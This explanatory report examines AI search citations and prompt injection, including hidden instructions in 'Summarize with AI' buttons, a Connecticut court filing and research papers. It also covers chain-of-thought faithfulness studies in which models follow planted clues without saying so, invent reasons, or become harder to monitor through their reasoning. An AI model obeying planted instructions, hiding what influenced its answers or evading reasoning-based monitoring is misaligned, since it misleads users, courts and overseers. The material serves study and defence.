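The paper's abstract concludes that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, a stronger claim than the test supports. The documents behind that figure were already relevant, so the model might have cited some of them on a second run even without the added phrase, and the paper reports no control for this. Also, when the model cites an altered document, that doesn't prove the original citation was unfaithful. The 12 percent figure for random documents is clearer evidence of word matching, though it comes from one model released in 2024.

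A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in the cited document. If the model kept the same answer and the same citation, the document could hardly have been the source of the answer. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

### How often the cited page supports the sentence

Many citations fail even the simpler test of correctness. Google's AI Overviews are summaries with links, shown above the ordinary search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11 percent of the claims. About 4 percent of all claims conflicted with the pages, and 7 percent did not appear in the text that the researchers' program could retrieve, so the program may have missed support for some of them.

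The results for health questions were much worse. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google about 3,600 of them in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited included that advice.

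The two studies used different questions and checking programs, so the gap between 11 percent and 43 percent unsupported does not measure how much worse Google is on health. The health questions were long and often clinically complex. The health study's checking program also tended to reject statements that human reviewers considered supported, although the 56.7 percent is corrected for its errors.

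Agnoli and colleagues also had a model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. An overview can repeat a mistake from a page it cites, or give sound advice that appears in none of its sources. Overviews lacked sources most often on questions the researchers classed as high-risk, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. For these questions, 17.6 percent of overviews cited no sources, compared with 6.4 percent for low-risk ones.

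### Journalists check the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest checks of chatbots' news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots the same 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

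They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
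| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a crude joke from one of the broadcaster's comedy programmes as if the joke were news reporting. The link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the quoted material. Readers who saw the name Radio France and didn't open the link could easily miss the error.

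The 45 percent can include true answers with a missing or wrong link, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people include such a request, and it may have led the chatbots to attribute claims to a broadcaster that had not made them. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. The study did not test the same questions on an ordinary search engine.

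The chatbots seemed to be improving. In the BBC's own reviews, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the later one. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition appears to have come out.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports that many answers were accurate, but that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. A 2026 study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Both used different questions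 and standards from the broadcasters, so we can't tell from them whether the broadcasters' 45 percent figure has gone up or down.

### One new web page

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily an outsider could change a chatbot's answers. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It described competitive hot dog eating as popular among technology reporters and gave the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explained that ChatGPT picked up the story.

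The trick needed only a page for the model to find, not hidden instructions. Few people had probably written about tech journalists' skill at eating hot dogs, so a search would have returned little else. The page's title also closely matched the question someone testing the trick would ask, and relevance to the question is what swayed the models in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

Germain chose a subject with almost no competing pages, so his success doesn't show that one blog post could change an answer about vaccines. But many commercial questions are nearly as obscure. A small company that publishes its own ranking of the best heater repairers in a town might have few competing pages. Germain had heard that people were already using the method widely.

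### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. A March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, quotes an estimate that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024 (the audit is reproduced in the AI Incident Database). NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33 percent of the time. The German broadcaster DW reported that the chatbots gave correct information in less than half of cases and declined to answer in the rest.

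A research team got a much lower figure the following month. The team asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, and reported the results in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. The team criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation.

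The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's questions or from equally narrow ones that the team had written to match Pravda stories, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims. The lower figure is also limited because its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, which makes them far less informative than answers to 416 different questions. Neither side sampled questions that ordinary people ask, so neither figure measures how often users see these claims.

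The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard suspects "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that their claims enter training data or search results. The Harvard journal's study attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that both could be causes. A network that writes about subjects nobody else covers is exploiting a data void, whether or not its owners meant to influence chatbots.

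Live search may have led chatbots to repeat more false claims at first. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of NewsGuard's questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of answers with false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent. Search gives a chatbot material for answering questions it might otherwise decline. The models also changed over that year, so search may not account for the whole increase.

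More recent results are better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), compared with 18 of 120 pages of ordinary search results (15 percent). The comparison favored search engines, because a results page passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the results themselves, and failure rates varied widely between companies.

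Related research supports the idea that missing information is a large part of the problem. Abu-Fadel writes that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. A published correction is a reliable source that a search can find.

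### What search adds and what the links leave out

Retrieval lets a model answer questions about events after its training and about private documents it has never seen, such as a shop's current returns policy. It can also find sources the user would have missed. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that the only correction of some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found and summarised it for him. An answer with links is also easier to check than one from the model's memory alone.

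Most people don't seem to check, however. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent.

People who do click can see which pages a search found, but often not the queries that found them. The software may have rewritten the question, and Google told NPR that its overviews can draw on several related searches run in the background. A loaded query can return one-sided pages even when the user's question was neutral. Grok displayed its searches, which is how people discovered that it was searching for Musk's opinions.

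The links also don't show which pages the software found and rejected, or how it ranked them, so a reader can't judge its choice of pages. Google says that its overviews draw on "top web results", yet Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. For Agnoli and colleagues' health questions, the overviews cited only 44 percent of the top five ordinary results. But Xu and colleagues rated the cited websites as more credible, on average, than those on the first page.

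A link also opens a whole page, although the model may have received only a hundred words of it. If the customer with the heater follows the chatbot's link to the shop's returns policy, she will find the 30-day rule as the chatbot described it. The exception for heaters may be three paragraphs down, or on a separate page about product safety that the answer doesn't link to.

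## Hidden text planted for chatbots in links, web pages, papers and court filings

Someone who opens a page that a chatbot cites may not see all the text the model received, because the browser doesn't display some of it. The hidden text may include a prompt injection, an instruction planted for the model to follow. Companies have tried this to win recommendations, authors to get good reviews of their papers, and a litigant to win a motion.

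### Why a model can take a document's text as an instruction

A model receives "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining prompt injection*. Software adds labels marking where a retrieved page begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too, and only training makes a model treat them as boundaries. A model can therefore give a sentence in a web page the weight it should give only to the user's words.

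A model answering from a document should pass on commands meant for the user and disregard any meant for the model, but the wording alone does not always show which is which. Training the model to ignore every command in a document would not solve the problem, because users need some of them. A user who asks how to clean a heater, for example, needs to hear the manual's instruction "Unplug the heater before you clean it".

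### Why a person may see nothing

Software that prepares documents for a model often takes the text straight from the file, including text that a browser or PDF reader would not display. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes planting six instructions for AI assistants in a fake council page about bin collections. Four reached the model as ordinary page text. A person reading the page saw an annual charge of £52, while the model also received a request to tell the user that the service was free.

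Website owners used invisible text 25 years ago to raise their pages' search rankings, according to Walsh (2026) in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. WhatsApp also put notes on its help pages that readers couldn't see, but it wrote them for its own chatbot.

Once software has extracted the text from a PDF, a security filter may be unable to tell whether a person could have seen it. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) therefore built a detector that examines the file's structure as well as its wording. It correctly classified 95.9 percent of a test set of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and 973 closely matched harmless ones. An existing filter that received only the extracted text missed many of the hidden instructions. A program generated all the files, and the researchers warn that the detector may do worse on real documents or on unfamiliar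 ways of hiding text.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a button that opens the visitor's chatbot and asks it to summarise the page. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using these buttons to plant instructions in chatbots' memories. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. (Some news reports wrongly gave the number of companies as 50.)

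The prompts typically contained a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some included whole passages of advertising for the chatbot to remember. The companies were legitimate businesses, including health and financial sites and a security firm. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to a website.

These links put the text into the chat box as if the user had typed it, so the model receives it as a user message. Even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly could comply, because users are allowed to ask a chatbot to remember things. The text is visible in the chat, but someone who only wants a summary may not read it. If the chatbot saves the note, it is stored with the user's other saved memories and can affect recommendations weeks later.

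Microsoft's evidence is much stronger for the attempts than for their effects. It illustrated the technique with a fictional website, which an assistant's memory page listed as a trusted source after a click. It did not report how many people clicked the real links, how many chatbots saved the notes or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, is hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier.

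Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters out known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content and lets users view and delete saved memories. The separation may not help much here, because the planted text arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking it and to delete any saved memories they don't recognise. Companies can search their email for chatbot links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

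It also suggests asking the chatbot to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation may leave out the planted note, so checking the list of saved memories is more direct.

### A court filing in Connecticut

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group. The file contained tiny white text telling any AI model that read it to agree with the motion and to help reverse a clerk's earlier decision. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed unusual white space and looked more closely. The judge ordered the plaintiff to explain, but the next filings contained more hidden text, this time jokes and a video link, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*.

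The plaintiff called the instructions an "audit" of whether the court used AI to read filings. In an email to 404 Media, the plaintiff argued that the instructions could do no harm, since either no AI would read them or the AI would reveal that the court was using it. But an AI system could also follow the instructions and mislead somebody at the court. For a neutral audit, the plaintiff could have asked for a harmless code word instead of agreement with the motion.

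Judge Walter Spader Jr. rejected the explanation on 6 August. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other's knowledge, in passages quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026). The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but the judge held that the attempt itself was wrong. Connecticut's new court rule on AI requires people to verify what a chatbot produces but does not cover hidden text meant to manipulate one. The judge therefore relied on the general duty of good faith and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings.

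The judge imposed no fine. The plaintiff can continue the case but must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office. In his decision, the judge also welcomed honest use of AI by people who can't afford a lawyer. He used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling on the same problem. Techdirt reports that a labour court in the Brazilian case fined the lawyers responsible.

### Hidden requests for favourable reviews

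Conferences and journals ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers give the work to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions for such chatbots in 17 papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 examples on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Ten were requests for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three outlined an entire review, with impressive strengths and trivial weaknesses. The true number is probably higher, because authors could have removed the text before posting their papers.

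Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using chatbots. Lin replied that a genuine trap would not need to benefit the person who set it, and that all 18 papers contained requests for praise. This reply also applies to the plaintiff's "audit".

ICML, a leading machine learning conference, banned its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with language models, but it still declared hidden requests for good reviews to be scientific misconduct. Its statement, quoted in Willison (2025), compares making such a request to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. The statement permits hidden text meant only to detect whether a reviewer used a chatbot. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes a major conference that rejected a paper for misconduct over hidden text, although its rules did not yet explicitly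 forbid it.

Whether hidden text raises a paper's score seems to depend on the text's wording and on the score the paper would otherwise have received. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) tested text with instructions on which strengths the model should emphasise and which weaknesses it should play down. According to Lin, this kind of manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a simpler hidden request, of the kind found in real papers, and saw no clear benefit. The model already rated the two test papers at about 8 without the request, so their scores had little room to rise. It also listed weaknesses even though the hidden text told it not to. In Lin's own test, hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), which used real review data,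 concluded that the risk of manipulation was high.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found high scores before any text was planted. Another conference had rejected the papers it used, but they scored above the borderline for acceptance, perhaps because their authors had improved them since. One of the review systems it tested usually cuts off a paper's conclusion to save space, so text hidden there might never reach the model. The researchers therefore inserted the text directly into the model's input.

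In 2026 ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the conference chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. It then hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{170{,}000 \times 169{,}999}{2} \approx 14.4 \text{ billion}$$

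so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by chance. The conference detected 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. Someone checked each case by hand. Many authors have to review other papers in return for having their own considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers because the designated reviewer had broken the agreement.

Before the submission deadline, most of the leading models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. But adding two phrases is harmless, and a model may be less likely to follow a hidden instruction to change its verdict on a paper. The trap also caught only careless reviewers, since anyone who rewrote the chatbot's text could have removed the phrases.

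### Who was misled

| Hidden text | Intended victim | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' prompts in summary buttons | The chatbot's user | One demonstration of a saved memory, but no measured change in recommendations |
| The plaintiff's instructions in court filings | The judge, court staff or the other side | None, because the court did not use AI to review filings |
| Authors' requests in research papers | The conference, through a reviewer's chatbot | Higher scores in some experiments |

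The user of a summary button is the least able to trace a recommendation to its cause, because she may have clicked the button weeks earlier. She can still inspect her chatbot's memory. The judge had the original file, and his court's staff read it themselves, so they had a chance to notice the white space, which they would not have seen in an AI summary.

Hidden text in a research paper may fool a reviewer who has already broken the rules, but the harm falls on the conference, which gets a distorted review, and on honest authors, who may lose places to worse papers. Authors can also be misled when a paper contains no hidden request for praise. The 795 reviews went to authors whose reviewers had promised not to use a language model, and those authors could not easily tell that a chatbot had been involved. ICML did not judge whether the reviews were bad.

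### How well current models resist and report hidden text

A large public competition tested whether attackers could manipulate a model without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an assistant checking a user's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model's final reply gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers usually can't do.

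Even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some scenarios are harder than others and attackers learn from failure. Later tests therefore measured success over 15 attempts directly, using attacks collected by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

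| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the Claude figures from Anthropic, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings, so small differences between their models mean little. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of this kind.

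Software around the model helps too. In separate browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and never with them. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. An operator that uses the model without them would be less protected.

Older and smaller models are far more vulnerable to planted instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in artificial documents that models used to produce compliance records. The attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent against GPT-4o, and 84 to 90 percent against three small open-weight models. Four types of attack succeeded at most 5 percent of the time against Sonnet 5, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often to bring the average up to 10.7 percent.

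These figures measure whether models resist hidden instructions, not whether they tell the user about them. If a model ignores a planted instruction without mentioning it, its answer may be sound, but a judge reading that answer would not learn that one side had tampered with a filing. There is much less evidence on how often models disclose hidden text. Techdirt mentions tests by lawyers in which some models pointed it out and others did not.

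When 404 Media gave ChatGPT the Connecticut motion and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. The reporters then asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, and ChatGPT replied that it had "noticed and ignored it". They described only one run and no comparison with a copy without the hidden text, so this can't confirm that the text had no influence.

A model may notice hidden text and still act on it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five ordinary questions and an extra problem that was invisible on the page. Claude and OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, both noticed something odd about the document but solved the invisible problem anyway. They may have done so because the request was harmless and resembled the rest of the task. A teacher could spot the extra answer by comparing the answer sheet with the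 quiz, but if hidden text made a model leave a paper's main weakness out of a review, the review would contain no such obvious sign.

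## Whether a model says what influenced its answer

When 404 Media's reporters asked ChatGPT about the hidden text in the Connecticut motion, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. Such a reply is useful evidence only if the model can identify what influenced its answer and its instructions allow it to say so. A shop's chatbot, for example, might be unable to explain accurately why it recommended a heater. Or its context might contain one line that explains the recommendation and another that tells it to keep that line secret.

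### The hint experiment

Researchers test whether models can report an influence by adding one to the context. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a clue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer switches to B, the clue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions the clue. An explanation that names what influenced the answer is called faithful.

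Suppose 40 answers in a 100-question test switch to the clue's option, and the explanation mentions the clue in 10 of those. The disclosure rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. The other 60 questions don't count because the clue didn't change the answer.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that suggested answers swayed models whose step-by-step explanations never mentioned the suggestion, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Models trained to reason at length before answering seemed to disclose such influence more often. In Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 described the clue's influence 59 percent of the time, and a DeepSeek model without such training did so 7 percent of the time.

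Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported disclosure rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 across six types of clue. Reasoning that left out the clue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training led a model to exploit clues for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

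### Allowing for chance

Some answers would have switched by chance even without the clue. In those cases the model has no influence to report, so counting the omission as a failure makes the disclosure rate too low.

Anthropic's correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. The number of switches to options that the clue did not favour then shows how many chance switches to expect towards the clue. Suppose each question has *n* options, *k* answers switch to the clue's option, *m* of those mention the clue, and *u* answers switch to some other option. In simplified notation,

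$$\text{corrected disclosure rate} = \frac{m}{k - \dfrac{u}{n-2}}$$

Suppose each question in the invented test has four options, and 12 answers switch to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the one the clue suggested. That is an average of 6 per option, so about 6 of the 40 switches to the clue's option would also be due to chance. The clue would have caused the other 34, which makes the corrected rate 10 out of 34, or 29 percent.

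The correction can be too small when the clue points to the right answer. A model that can rule out two options will guess between the remaining two, so chance switches won't spread evenly across the options. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, demonstrated this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, with no clue either time. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had included a clue to the right answer, those 16 switches could have been mistaken for hidden influence from the clue. Clues that point to wrong answers largely avoid this problem.

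### Which clues models mention

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using only clues that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning disclosed the clue in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate varied by clue and by model. Across models, it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size.

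| What the clue claimed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The clue that models disclosed least often is also the most similar to everyday hidden context, because a memory system or a compacted conversation could easily contain a line about what the model said before.

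The rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. For the figures in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the clue to reach its answer. Young also tried a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as disclosure. This method gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor clue, instead of 53.9 percent. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor but often did not present the professor's opinion as their reason.

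DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 74.8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young worded the clues more explicitly. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the research organisation Redwood Research, could not reproduce Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek-R1 with a recent Claude model as judge, but came close with an older Claude model. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

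### Reasoning that the reader does not see

These rates describe the model's reasoning, but many users see only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a program searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the clue. Of 10,506 cases where the answer matched a misleading clue, 55.4 percent had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4 percent in both, 0.5 percent only in the answer and 11.8 percent in neither. About a third of the visible answers therefore contained such words.

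OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. Its reasoning contained the words 93 percent of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned them in its reasoning, it usually mentioned them in its answer too.

The word search probably exaggerates the gap, because its lists included common words such as "consistent" and "source", which are more likely to appear by chance in long reasoning than in a short answer. But chance matches are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as GPT-OSS-120B's. Young suggests that training may be responsible, because rewarding correct answers does not reward a model for mentioning a clue to the user.

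### When a model has to write its reasoning down

METR objected that the clues in these experiments were too easy. A model can use "the answer is B" without writing anything about it, so it is no surprise when the reasoning doesn't mention the clue. METR therefore wrote harder clues, such as an email containing a riddle, where adding four to the riddle's solution gave the answer. It paired them with mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a correct one almost certainly came from the clue.

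METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model could use only by reasoning in writing. In three of them, the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked the clue out. METR also gave the reasoning, without the clue, to a second model, which detected 99.3 percent of the runs in which the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the rest.

METR used a looser standard than Anthropic and counted reasoning as faithful if it showed the main steps, even if the model gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. The prompts also pushed models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The result is still good evidence that a model would have trouble keeping a complicated plan out of its written reasoning.

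METR warns that simple influences, such as a tendency to flatter the user, may leave no trace in a model's reasoning. Most of the hidden context described in earlier sections is also simple, so it may leave no trace either. For example, a model needs no calculation to follow a retailer's instruction to be upbeat about heaters.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that an explanation that omits the clue can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Suppose a chatbot recommends a heater because of its price, its size and the retailer's request, but lists only the first two reasons. Both are true, but the customer could have worked them out herself, while knowing about the retailer's request would have made her cautious.

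Incomplete explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared how well other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model studied, and corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models.

### Models from 2026

Redwood's post found that all 30 models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong clues. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most often, and they rarely mentioned doing so. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported that some of its newer models hardly used clues any more, which would have made the hint experiment uninformative.

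All 30 models also disclosed correct clues less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. For the newest commercial models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may sometimes have left out a mention of the clue.

METR's reassurance also depends on models needing to write their reasoning down, which is becoming less true. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. The model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it is better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes. This control would make it easier for the model to hide things, but doesn't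 mean that it does.

Anthropic's own audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes a full set of tests. A full set would include hint experiments and tests of whether the answer changes when researchers alter or reword the reasoning. If the answer stays the same after a supposedly essential step is deleted, the model probably did not depend on that step.

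### What a model may say about its instructions

An operator might tell a model not to disclose an instruction, even if the model could report it accurately. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, and many tell the model to do the same. Secrecy makes it harder for people to get around safeguards and for competitors to copy a company's methods.

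Microsoft suggests wording for this in a workshop for people who build services on OpenAI's models. Neumann and colleagues quote phrases from it that tell the model to "respectfully decline" to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A chatbot that follows this wording withholds its rules but confirms that it has some. However, the quoted wording makes no exception for a rule that works against the user, such as WhatsApp's note about regulators. The word "permanent" is presumably meant to stop users from talking the chatbot out of its rules, but an operator can rewrite a system prompt at any time, as xAI did several times in one week.

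OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish withholding information from lying. Under the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model could be vague about an operator's instructions or refuse to discuss them, but it could not lie about them. OpenAI has since published newer editions, most recently in October 2026, so the current wording may differ. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lets Claude decline to share a system prompt but tells it not to deceive people. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions.

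Suppose the customer asks the shop's chatbot whether the retailer told it to promote a particular heater, and the retailer did. Under either company's rule, the chatbot may answer "I can't discuss my instructions" but not "No". The refusal doesn't mislead her, but she learns little from it, because a chatbot with a harmless system prompt about tone and formatting might refuse in the same words.

A rule against lying also does little to help a customer who never asks what influenced the answer. For example, models brought up sponsored flights without making the sponsorship clear.

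### Asking "what influenced this answer?"

Asking a model why it gave an answer can produce a convincing but false explanation. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99 percent of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence giving a reason to avoid Einstein into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Most of the new lists left him out, and they asked the models why.

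When the planted reason was plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, the models reported it in 14.2 to 70.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the reason was a hatred of humans, they reported it in 1.0 to 17.9 percent. When they didn't report the planted reason, they often gave unrelated but respectable ones, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

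The rates may be somewhat low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even after lists that still included the expected name. The planted text was also in the model's reasoning, where no operator or website would normally put it. In a small comparison, the researchers put the instruction in the user's message instead, and the model correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. The experiment therefore shows that models can invent reasons, but not how often they do so when a system prompt influenced the answer.

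Asking a model directly about hints has the opposite problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that contained misleading hints, and their reasoning mentioned the hint 20.7 percent of the time. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4 percent of cases, they said they had noticed one. But the question and its hint were still in the context, so a model could have noticed the hint only after being asked.

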